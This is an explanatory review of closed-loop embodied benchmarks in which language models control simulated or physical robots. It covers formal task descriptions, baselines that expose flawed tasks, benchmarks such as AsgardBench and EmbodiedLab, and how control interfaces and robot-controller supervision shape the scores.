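# Closed-loop embodied benchmarks for language models: design choices, validity and the case for real-world evaluation

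## What a closed-loop embodied benchmark is

A closed-loop embodied benchmark is a test in which a language model controls a robot or simulated body and sees the result of each action, or short group of actions, before choosing the next. "Embodied" means that the model acts through a body with a particular location, which can be in the wrong room or have its hand full when the model needs to open a door. The benchmark consists of a set of tasks, an interface through which the model perceives and acts, and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Researchers use these tests to compare models and to find out how much of its learning from text and pictures a model can use in a physical setting.

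A language model cannot move anything by itself, so software called a harness has to connect it to the body. The harness puts the camera images and other sensor readings into the model's prompt along with the instruction, then turns the model's reply into a command that the robot or simulator can carry out. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) compares the model to a puppeteer and describes the robot as one more tool, like a calculator or a web search.

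A model can command a robot in very different ways. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, models set motor torques directly, wrote Python programs that ran the robot, trained a controller by trial and error, or steered one that someone else had trained. The choice of control method affected results as much as the choice of model did. On simulated kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot arms, models that commanded the arm's movements themselves succeeded in between 0 and 5.5% of attempts in July 2026. Every model did far better when a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained on robot data to turn images and an instruction into motion, proposed the movements and the language model accepted or changed them. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness and control interface.

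### One episode

An episode is one attempt at one task. *EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the loop in a few lines of pseudocode. One of its simpler household tasks, finding out whether there is an egg in the fridge, is enough to illustrate the loop.

The simulator loads a furnished 3D scene, places the agent at its starting point and renders a picture of the agent's view, such as a hallway. The model receives the picture, the task and a list of options, which includes movements, interactions such as opening the fridge, and several possible answers. It writes a short line of reasoning and picks an option, perhaps "move forward". The simulator carries out the move and returns a new picture, with a note on whether the action worked. The picture, action and note go into the history that the model receives at the next step. A few moves later, the closed fridge comes into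 view. If the model tries to open it from across the kitchen, the action fails, and the model can read this in the note and move closer. Then it opens the fridge, receives a picture of the shelves and picks an answer.

After every action, the program compares the true state of the scene with the task's success conditions. The episode ends in success once all the conditions hold, and in failure if the model gives a wrong answer or uses up its 24 steps. Expert demonstrators needed about 11 steps on average, so the limit allows some extra steps. In January 2025, the best of 19 models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 25% of episodes. People new to the tasks succeeded in 97% with the same pictures and options, and an agent that picked options at random succeeded in about 5%.

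### Hidden state and the formal description

The program that judges the episode knows whether the egg is there before the agent has left the hallway. The agent has only its pictures. Whatever matters to the task but lies outside the agent's current observation is hidden state, and an environment that contains hidden state is partially observable. The standard formal description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, write it down for agents that follow language instructions. With slightly different letters, it has these parts:

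- $S$, the set of states. A state $s_t$ describes the whole world at step $t$, including the inside of the shut fridge.
- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent.
- $\Omega$, the set of possible observations, such as camera images.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the transition rule: how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier makes a difference to it.
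- $O(o_t \mid s_t)$, the observation rule, which links the state to what reaches the agent.
- $L$, the instruction, and $g_L(s)$, the goal test, which equals 1 if state $s$ satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. (For the egg question, count the chosen answer as part of the state.)
- $T$, the limit on the number of steps.

At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and chooses its next action using a policy $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$. The success rate over many episodes estimates the probability that $g_L(s_\tau) = 1$ at some step $\tau \le T$.

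The policy takes $h_t$ as its input because the agent never gets $s_t$. This makes memory part of the test. The hallway looks the same before and after a visit to the kitchen, and only the history shows that the visit happened. Benchmarks differ in how much history they give the model. Cheng and colleagues supplied the images from earlier steps. Yang and colleagues found that several past images tended to confuse the models of early 2025, so they relied mostly on the current image and a written record of earlier actions.

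### Open loop and closed loop

In an open loop the model chooses the whole sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ from $L$ and $o_0$ alone and cannot revise it. Berman and colleagues used both open and closed loops with a four-legged robot. In one task the model got a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and had to write every command in advance. In another it ordered a turn, then had to notice from the next camera frame that the robot had not turned far enough and correct the turn. The models they tested still failed at long open-loop plans.

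A planner that acts one step at a time can still be open-loop. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that picked household skills one by one ("find an apple", "pick up the apple"). Its baseline planner chose each skill based on the instruction and the skills already chosen. It did not use observations, so if the agent failed to pick up the apple, the planner carried on as though the pickup had succeeded.

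Early evidence on how much feedback helps is thin. When Choi and colleagues added an error message after each failed step, along with a few examples of replanning, the larger of two Llama 2 models went from 45 to 50 successes in 208 episodes and the smaller one fell from 44 to 37. Chance could explain either change. When Yang and colleagues removed feedback, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8, but these drops amount to only five and four episodes on a set of 50 tasks. *ChatGPT Empowered Long-Step Robot Control in Various Environments* (2023) reports a bigger effect on a smaller sample. ChatGPT's action sequences worked in 5 of 14 scenarios on the first try, and in all 14 after it rewrote the failed ones in response to feedback. Seven of the nine failures needed only one round of feedback.

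*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) also supports this. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra reviewed and refined the movements that a VLA proposed before the robot made them. This did substantially better than either model alone or open-loop execution, though frequent reviews used a great many tokens.

### What simpler tests can and cannot reveal

Question answering about images is cheaper, and every model gets the same input. It can test whether a model recognises a fridge or can tell which of two objects is nearer, but not whether the model would move to get the image it needs. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested the two abilities separately on 15 models, the newest from 2025. They judged the models' descriptions of single images satisfactory. But when the models had to find an object, walk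 up to it and centre the camera on it, the best one, OpenAI's o3, succeeded about 35% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet never did.

A written plan is another substitute. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave models a complete symbolic description of the starting state, had them write out every action in advance, and ran the actions in a simulator. The advantage of this method is that it helps show why a plan fails. On 100 household activities, GPT-4o's plans reached the goal 47% of the time, and 36% of the plans broke down because a step was missing, such as opening a box before taking something out of it.

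Such a score could underestimate or overestimate closed-loop performance. A model that omits opening the box from its plan loses credit, but in a closed loop it might find that it cannot reach inside and then open the box. The score could also be too high because the model is given a list of where everything is, which it would not have in a real kitchen.

The closed-loop test covers search, perception and recovery together, so a failure alone does not show which of them caused it. To find out, Yang and colleagues had to go through 110 of GPT-4o's failed episodes. Perception errors made up only 4% of the total in household tasks with high-level commands, but 33% in tasks with a robot arm.

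### A short history

The early benchmarks are outdated as measures of what models can do, but their designs are still in use. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) contains some 25,000 English instructions for tasks in 120 simulated rooms. A typical task is to put a hot potato slice on the counter, for which the agent must cut a slice, heat it and put that same slice in the right place. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as slicing the only apple when the task calls for a whole one. The best baseline, a network trained on demonstrations, completed under 5% of the tasks, while people completed 91%.

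A year later, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) rebuilt these households as a text game, *ALFWorld*, in which the agent reads a description of the room, types a command and reads "Nothing happens" if the command fails. Their agent solved 40% of the text games set in familiar rooms. In the 3D version, where it relied on an object detector and a movement planner, it solved 19%. With perfect detection and movement it solved 37%, so errors in those two steps caused most of the drop.

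LoTa-Bench and Embodied Agent Interface followed in 2024, after researchers began using general language models as household planners. LoTa-Bench replaced human raters with an automatic check of the final state. GPT-3 completed 21% of its ALFRED tasks, and GPT-4 completed 40% in a modified set-up. In 2025, EmbodiedBench added camera images and finer control, with 1,128 tasks in four environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64% of the household tasks derived from ALFRED, but no model exceeded 29% on the robot-arm tasks.

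In 2026 the field moved to general models that control robots by writing code or by outputting the control values directly. As late as August 2025 the model was still assisting people, as in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), where a team of Anthropic staff with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done with a robot dog than a team without it. By July 2026, three newer Claude models tested by Berman and colleagues were writing Python controllers that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds. In September, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reported 48% success on a subset of RoboDojo, a test of precise manipulation, when the model shared control with a vision-language-action model (VLA).

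*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that by October GPT-6-Astra was scoring close to the maximum on the LIBERO family. The difference between this result and the 5.5% from July does not measure progress on the same test, because GPT-6-Astra had studied demonstrations of the tasks beforehand, had written itself notes and helper programs, and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

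Readers can infer little about how a test was run from the benchmark's name alone. *AgentSpec* (2026) ran "ALFRED" in June 2026 as seven selected tasks with a 200-step limit, and gave the agent a list of nearby objects along with its images. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) used ALFWorld with a menu of ten skills.

### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability it is said to measure. EmbodiedBench is meant to test vision-driven agents, and GPT-4o scored 56.3% on its ALFRED-based household tasks. But when Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks without images, GPT-4o scored 58.0%. The household score therefore hardly measures vision, since GPT-4o seems to have needed only the written feedback and the examples in the prompt to reach it. The images did matter on the navigation tasks, where removing them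 cut GPT-4o's score from 57.7% to 17.4%.

External validity is how far a result holds for other layouts, models, robots and places. The best baseline that Shridhar and colleagues trained on ALFRED completed 4.0% of test tasks in rooms used for training and 0.4% in new rooms. A similar score in both kinds of room doesn't necessarily show better generalization. A Llama 2 planner tested by Choi and colleagues scored 17.8% in familiar rooms and 17.7% in unfamiliar ones, but it planned without seeing the rooms.

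Anyone who builds a closed-loop benchmark has to decide at least the following:

- which tasks to set, and whether a good guess made in advance could solve them
- what the agent observes, and how much of its own history it gets back
- what it may command, from motor torques up to "open the fridge"
- what else the harness supplies (without the ten worked examples in the prompt, success on the basic household tasks of Yang and colleagues fell to around 40%)
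- how much the agent may spend, and whether the world waits while the model computes its next move
- what counts as success, and whether partial progress earns anything
- what to compare the score with: people, random choice, or the trained robot controller working alone
- how many layouts to use and how many attempts to make in each
- which models to test, from which providers and on which dates
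- whether to stay in simulation or use a physical robot

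## Choosing tasks that cannot be solved without feedback

A task belongs in a closed-loop benchmark only if an agent needs feedback to pass it. An agent might pass without feedback by guessing, by recalling the answer from training, or by following a fixed script. Designers can check for this by running a simple agent that can pass only in these ways. Such baselines cost little to run compared with a frontier model, and they have exposed flaws in several published benchmarks.

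### Guessing

The simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents by checking whether a database ends up in the right state. When a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A household task would have the same flaw if its goal could already be met at the start, as with "make sure the fridge is shut" when it is already shut.

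The next baseline is an agent that acts at random. *CogArena* (2026), a set of interactive behavioural experiments for multimodal agents, includes 100 sessions with a script that pressed random valid keys. The script passed some of the original scoring checks so easily that the developers tightened two, dropped one and replaced another.

An agent that beats a random one may only be following a simple rule of thumb. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games in which the agent must discover both the rules and the goal. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that strategies without any intelligent exploration can reach a solution in all 25 public games. The scoring formula offers some protection, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns only a quarter of the credit.

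*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of guessing in an embodied test. The agent had to walk to a target object in a simulated house and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along the way, such as which room contained the kettle. In a November 2026 run with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, the agent reached none of its 200 targets and travelled about a metre on average, but still answered 45.5% of 800 questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% without any images, and choosing at random would give 33.0%.

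The harness partly caused the agent's failure to move, because it ended an episode after eight steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. But whatever the cause, the failure would not have shown in the answers. When Garg and colleagues gave the model pictures from the correct route, its score rose to 57.4%, so only about 12 points depended on having seen the house.

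The model got 60.3% of the questions about the order of events right from the answer options alone, without seeing the question. For questions about how many rooms the route had passed through, the number of pictures supplied from the correct route often equalled the answer, so counting them would score 59.5%.

### Fixed scripts

A designer can check whether a fixed script could solve a task by running the same system without feedback. In *VLCP* (2026), a model controls a robot arm by writing code and rewriting it every 50 steps. This system succeeded in 35.1% of episodes (interval 24.0–48.1%). With the same simulator, tasks and model, success was close to zero when the model wrote the code once and could not revise it.

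A gap like this shows that feedback helps the model, but the task may still be solvable without it. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) found that replanning helped even in scenes where nothing changed by itself, largely because the first plan was often wrong. A better planner could get such a task right the first time, and the gap would disappear.

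A stricter check is to write the best script by hand, using everything the designer knows about the tasks, and run it on every layout. If the script often succeeds, the task doesn't need feedback, even if today's models plan badly. A mechanical puzzle such as the Lockbox, in which some parts hold others in place, would fail this check if its arrangement never changed, because the script from one solved episode would work in all the others.

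### Scenes with only one sensible task

An instruction can be as redundant as feedback. Suppose that a robot has trained in a kitchen where the only thing it ever did was put the bowl on the plate. It can ignore what anyone tells it and still succeed. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, call this flaw low scene entropy and measure it as the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known. When every task has the same number of training demonstrations, this comes to

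$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_s n_s \log_2 n_s$$

bits, where $n_s$ is the number of tasks that start from scene $s$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. If every scene has one task, $H$ is zero.

In two of the four LIBERO suites, Spatial and Object, the starting scene determines the task, leaving zero bits of uncertainty. The Goal suite's ten tasks share one scene, which leaves $\log_2 10 = 3.322$ bits, and the long tasks leave 0.200. The average is 0.880 bits, less than the one bit in a choice between two equally likely tasks. Guo and colleagues built 75 tasks on six starting scenes, four with 16 tasks each and the others with 7 and 4, which leaves 3.782 bits, or roughly a choice among 14 equally likely tasks.

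*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO with the instructions blanked out. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. On the Object suite it hardly changed (98.4% to 98.2%), but on the Goal suite it fell to 10.0%, the score a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. An older VLA, π0, depended more on the instructions, and its average fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also reports almost no change on the Object suite, but its only large drop was on the long tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured a modest one.

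Giving the robot a different instruction reveals more than giving it none. When Fang and colleagues asked for other feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original training task in 78.6%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar swap, in which the same policy followed the new instruction where it was the only cue but ignored it where the layout predicted the task.

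RoboFollow tests whether many tasks per scene are enough to fix this. Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each task, then tested them at four levels:

- L0 repeats the training scenes and instructions.
- L1 keeps the instruction and swaps objects around.
- L2 keeps the layout and recombines familiar words into a new instruction.
- L3 changes both.

One training instruction is to pick up the block to the right of the red ball. At L1 the red and green balls have swapped places, so a different block is correct. The main measure, the intent score, gives credit for going after the correct object even if the gripper fumbles it.

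The added tasks made the instruction necessary. In the scene with the coloured balls, the strongest policy, π0.5, completed 98.8% of L0 attempts with the instruction and 6.3% without it. But π0.5 hadn't necessarily understood the instruction. Its intent score in that scene fell from 99.1% at L0 to 45.5% at L1, and π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. π0 seems to have learned to connect each sentence with a fixed spot on the table. A benchmark therefore needs several tasks per scene and layouts that the agent has not practised on.

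A small trial on a physical robot also supports this. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions used in training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions were for different tasks, though, so part of the drop could come from those tasks being harder.

These results all come from policies trained on the benchmark's own scenes. A general language model that has never seen LIBERO has no such habits, but one that studies demonstrations first, as GPT-6-Astra did before its near-perfect LIBERO scores, might learn them. Running such a model with blank instructions would be an easy way to check.

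### One instruction, several correct plans

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) varies the scene so that the same instruction calls for different actions. The benchmark has 108 household tasks of 12 types. In one type, the agent must drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty, and empty or full of coffee. The sink may contain a potato, which the agent must remove before the tap will run. Microsoft explains the motive in its announcement of *AsgardBench*, saying that in many benchmarks an agent may be "just getting lucky" because the environment is predictable enough to script.

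At each turn the model writes a plan for all the remaining steps, but the harness carries out only the first. The model then receives images from before and after the action, along with the word "success" or "failure", and writes a new plan. The simulator handles walking, reaching and choosing a cupboard with enough space. An episode ends early if the agent tries ten impossible actions in a row or keeps repeating itself.

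Tupini and colleagues then removed the images, the success signals or both. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 76.5% of the tasks with images and 36.1% without. GPT-5.2 fell from 71.3% to 25.0% in a single run. Images matter in these tasks, whereas GPT-4o did just as well without them on the household tasks in EmbodiedBench.

Still, passing more than a third of the tasks blind is a lot. The prompt lists the objects in the scene and the rules of the simulated world, and the success signals let an agent test its guesses. For example, an attempt to drink from the mug fails if the mug is empty. A blind agent could also wash every dish in case it was dirty, though the step limit makes that risky.

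Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went through all the conditions:

| What Kimi-K2.5 received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Images and success signals | 68.8% |
| Images only | 55.2% |
| Success signals only | 21.9% |
| Neither | 14.2% |
| Detailed error messages, no images | 41.4% |

Without images or signals, the model gets no feedback from the world, so the 14.2% is in effect the score of a fixed script. GPT-4o scored zero in that condition.

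Detailed error messages, such as one stating that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, partly make up for missing images. The open model Qwen3-VL scored 38.3% with these messages and no images, compared with 32.4% with images and plain success signals. A designer who wants to test vision should therefore keep the error messages sparse.

To make sure every task was possible, Tupini and colleagues ran a scripted solver with perfect knowledge of the scene and kept only the tasks it finished. This proves that each task has a solution, but not that the images contain enough information to find it. In this simulator, for example, a toaster that is on can look almost the same as one that is off.

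### EmbodiedLab: finding out by acting

In AsgardBench, an agent can tell that a mug is dirty by looking at it. An agent can learn other facts only by changing something and observing the result. For example, a beam's stiffness is invisible until the beam carries a load. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is based entirely on facts of this kind and contains 35 experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry. The agent works at a simulated bench with a robot arm and sees through three cameras. It gets a goal, some public facts and the rules, but no method.

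Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden properties of the apparatus and $s_t$ for its state. What the agent observes is $o_t = h(s_t, \theta)$. Gao and colleagues require three conditions:

1. Success depends on $\theta$, so the episodes that succeed differ from one instance to the next.
2. $\theta$ is neither in the task description nor visible at the start.
3. The feedback to the agent's actions carries information about $\theta$.

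The first condition rules out memorised answers, and the second rules out answers that a model could read directly from the scene. The third makes the task solvable. An ordinary manipulation task fails the first two conditions because its instruction specifies the target state.

In the cantilever experiment, a metal strip sticks out from a clamp, and the agent must find the stiffness of both to within 0.5%. The program draws new values for every instance. The agent places weights on the strip, slides a digital gauge along a rail and reads the strip's height from a small screen. Both the strip and the clamp give under load, so the agent can't separate their effects with a single reading and has to try different loads at different distances. The strip is also slightly bent and the rail slightly tilted, by amounts that change with each instance, so the agent has to compare readings taken at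 the same position rather than rely on any one of them.

Thirty of the tasks require a definite result like this, usually a measured quantity. The other five require the best result the apparatus allows, such as the strongest bridge from limited material or the highest yield from a chemical reaction. In these five, the agent must also decide what is worth measuring and when to stop.

### Checking that the experiments are necessary

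For each of the 30 measurement tasks, Gao and colleagues worked out the best single answer an agent could give without doing any experiment. On average, this answer falls within the tolerance in only 4% of instances, because the correct value varies over a range 90 times the tolerance for the median task. But for the task with the narrowest range, six times the tolerance, a fixed answer could be right about a third of the time if the values are evenly spread. Even a correct guess would fail, though, because a run also has to include genuine instrument readings.

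For the five optimization tasks, the equivalent of guessing is using the design a textbook would recommend. Even if the robot builds it perfectly, that design passes in 6% of instances. The textbook design does best on the bridge task, where it passes in 20% of instances.

A fixed procedure is harder to rule out than a fixed answer. Gao and colleagues label 18 of the 30 measurement tasks "basic", which means that a standard experiment, planned in advance, gives a good enough result. The agent still needs feedback to move the arm and get the readings, but it doesn't need the readings to decide what to measure next. They label only four tasks, including titration, as experiments in which each measurement has to depend on the earlier ones. This matters more because Gao and colleagues also offer the benchmark for training, where an agent could memorize the standard procedures.

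They checked solvability more strictly than AsgardBench did. Their reference solver used the same interface as the agents, took its readings from the instruments and had no access to $\theta$. Its error was at most 0.55 times the tolerance on all 30 measurement tasks.

### Gates, milestones and interface levels

An agent submits one result per run. The run succeeds if every error is within its tolerance and the run passes every gate. Gates are yes-or-no requirements separate from accuracy. The agent must take its readings from an instrument during that run and under the right conditions, its reported set-up must match the real one, and it must put back every part it no longer needs.

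Six milestones show how far a failed run got. For the measurement tasks they are:

- L1: the robot has acted on the apparatus.
- L2: the apparatus is ready for a measurement.
- L3: the agent has one valid reading.
- L4: it has enough valid readings to work out the answer.
- L5: the submitted answer is accurate and passes every gate except tidying up.
- L6: the bench is back in order, so the run succeeds.

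The control interface has three levels. At T0 the agent gets camera images and the robot's own state, and commands joint positions and the gripper. T1 adds exact depth measurements, a tool for picking out objects in the image and a planner that avoids collisions. T2 adds ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, which Gao and colleagues took from successful runs by the GPT and Claude agents. They used T2 only to diagnose the four weaker agents.

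### Results for seven agents

At T0, the success rates in percent were:

| Agent | All 35 tasks | Basic (18) | Advanced (12) | Optimization (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7 | 36.1 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
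| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each task, but all these figures are consistent with two runs per task. If so, Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra by four successes in 70 runs, too few to rank the two providers. The gap between the top three agents and the other four is much larger.

The strong agents tended to fail late, with 49% to 56% of their failed runs ending after they had enough readings. In some of these runs, the agent misread a digit. In others, it had the right answer and sound evidence but left a part out of place, which happened in 21% to 45% of the runs that reached L5. The success rate therefore understates how often these agents found the right answer. The weaker agents mostly failed earlier, because grasps slipped or parts toppled.

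Loosening the tolerances tenfold would raise the average success rate on the measurement tasks only from 19.3% to 20.7%, so precision was rarely the problem. Moving from T0 to T1, which provides better vision and planning tools, raised success on those tasks by only 0 to 10 points. Ready-made skills made more difference to the weaker agents, raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate from 13.3% to 40.0%.

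Feedback should matter most on the optimization tasks, but 80% of the runs on them measured at most one design. An agent that measures only one design has nothing to compare it with.

### Taking over the acting, the method and the reading

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the work to find out which part caused the agents to fail. They ran three agents on five measurement tasks, one from each discipline. In one condition, the agents received a handout with the procedure and the formulas. In another, software tools carried out every physical operation. The agent named a part and a place, and the move always worked if it was physically possible. A third condition combined the handout and the tools. In the last, the agents received correct instrument readings as text and only had to calculate the answer.

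| What the agent still had to do | What this tests | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, choose a method, read instruments | the full task | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Act, read instruments | manipulation | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose a method, read instruments | experimental design | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read instruments | visual reading | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate (27 tasks, no bench) | physics and arithmetic | 96% | 96% | 100% |

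Each row measures something different. With the handout, the task is close to an ordinary robot-arm benchmark, where the agent already knows what to do and has to carry it out. The scores were the same with and without the handout. This doesn't show that the agents already knew the method, because a run that ends with a dropped part doesn't get far enough for the method to matter.

In the row below, where operations always worked, the agents planned the experiments themselves and mostly got them right. Many science benchmarks are set up this way, with experiments as text commands, and on such a benchmark these five tasks would have looked nearly solved. GPT-6 Astra scored 90% in this setting and 20% when operations could fail, on the same tasks and with the same tolerances.

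With both kinds of help, the agent has little left to do but read dials and screens. Yet scores were lower than without the handout. Gao and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the written steps without watching the bench, for example by reading a pointer before it had stopped moving. That may be right, but if each task had two runs, a ten-point difference is a single run. On that assumption, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each had one fewer successful run out of ten, which could easily be chance, while Kimi K3 had three fewer.

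The calculation row involves no robot, camera or feedback loop. It covers 27 tasks rather than five, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those above. On the same 27 tasks at T0, agents succeeded between 0% and 48% of the time. They knew the physics but failed mostly because they couldn't get good readings through their own actions.

The main comparison uses five tasks, and at T0 GPT-6 Astra's 20% came entirely from one of them, measuring the stiffness of a spring. All the experiments were simulated, with standard formulas for the circuits, optics and chemistry, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat any of them on a physical bench. Because contact with objects caused many of the failures, the results depend heavily on how accurately the simulator models a gripper closing on a small part.

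## Deciding what the agent sees and controls

In the EmbodiedLab comparison, GPT-6 Astra mostly succeeded once software moved the parts of the apparatus for it. A benchmark designer decides how much such help the agent gets by choosing the control interface (the kind of command the agent may give) and the observation channel (the form in which it receives the state of the world).

### The ladder of control interfaces

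With the lowest-level control interface, the model sets the force in every joint. At each higher level, other software does more of the work.

| What the model produces | What other software does | What is left to the model | What it suits testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | Almost nothing | Balance, timing and coordination, on top of the task itself | Grasp of physical dynamics |
| Target positions for the joints or gripper | Turns targets into torques | Finding objects, choosing a grasp, correcting misses | Turning images into precise movement |
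| Controller code | Runs the program, often many times a second | Foreseeing what may happen and writing rules for it | Programming a physical skill and debugging it |
| A reward and a training set-up | Trains a controller by trial and error | Defining good behaviour and noticing when training goes wrong | Robotics engineering |
| Instructions or corrections for a trained controller | Moves the body | Planning, navigation, knowing when to step in | What the model can do in a realistic robot system |

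Low-level control requires speed as well as skill. Balancing a four-legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but a language model can issue only one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model chose each command. Code and trained controllers avoid this problem because they run without the model.

Controller code can sit almost anywhere on the ladder, depending on the functions it may call. Some earlier systems gave the model a single function that stacked a list of objects in order. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such functions contribute by testing 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven manipulation tasks. In the hardest setting, the model had to combine basic tools itself, such as tools for outlining an object in an image and calculating joint angles. Average success rose when the model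 got examples of how to use the tools, rose again with ready-made functions, and was highest when it also got the exact positions of all objects. That last setting separates planning from perception, since a program that has exact positions can't fail because of a misread image.

Fu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should judge models mainly on the basic tools, because ready-made functions hide weaknesses in the model's reasoning. They also found that models could make up for much of the missing help by revising their programs after seeing the results. With several turns and written descriptions of what had changed in the scene, programs built from basic tools could match those built from ready-made functions.

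### Twelve models on several rungs

"Claude plays robotics", the July 2026 study by Berman and colleagues, covers every rung, but not with every robot. It tested twelve models from five providers. The simulated bodies were a pendulum, a one-legged hopper, a set of pinball flippers, a robot arm, a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29. The researchers invented the pinball task, which is to keep a ball in the air, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Most results come from 35 trials per model and setting, but the main results for the robot arm come from 200.

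The models ranked differently depending on the interface, so a ranking from one interface can't be assumed to hold for another. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote balancing programs for the four-legged robot that were about as good as those of the best Claude models, but they did far worse when they set the motor commands themselves. In the pinball task, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller, although it did relatively poorly with the other interfaces.

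A trained walking controller made much harder tasks possible. The model told the controller how fast to move forward, move sideways and turn, and received pictures from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks included getting through a maze, finding a hidden red sphere and returning to the start from memory. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 about 40. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, either by writing a controller or by training one.

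The models controlled the arm by sending seven numbers per step to move, turn, and open or close the gripper. After each movement they received images and force readings, but never the objects' coordinates. Mythos Preview had the best success rate on the 40 LIBERO tasks, at 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts). Several models scored zero, so they could be distinguished by partial progress but not by success rate. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object far more often than Opus 4.

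These figures are not a general limit on direct control. *VIA* (2026), also from July, gave the model a visual workspace in which it could position a virtual gripper and check the picture before moving the robot. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this interface reached 96.7% on three LIBERO tasks. It adds that such results can't be compared with those of Berman and colleagues, because the tasks, models and interfaces all differed. Models have also improved. In September, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reported that GPT-6 Astra, commanding an arm directly, succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts across ten mostly simple pick-and-place tasks.

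### Why supervision can lower a score

MolmoAct was the VLA whose proposals helped every model in the study by Berman and colleagues. But it did substantially worse with any of the models supervising it than it did alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that the VLA alone succeeds in a share $p$ of episodes. The supervisor spoils a share $b$ of those successes and rescues a share $r$ of the failures. The pair then succeeds in

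$$p(1-b) + (1-p)\,r$$

of episodes, which is more than $p$ only if $(1-p)\,r > p\,b$. With a VLA that succeeds 90% of the time, the supervisor must rescue failures at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils successes. With a VLA that always fails, there is nothing to spoil, and any rescue is a gain.

Berman and colleagues tested cases near both extremes. On the 40 LIBERO tasks, which were familiar to MolmoAct, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. They then made three new tasks in LIBERO scenes, and MolmoAct could not complete any of them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better on these tasks than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The sample is small, with 36 trials per model.

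How often a model accepted the proposals unchanged is some evidence of how well it judged them. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted most of them unchanged on the familiar tasks and far fewer on the new ones. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted them at roughly the same rate on both, so they apparently weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

The September study of GPT-6 Astra used a different VLA, π0.5, and ran Astra both with and without it:

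| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
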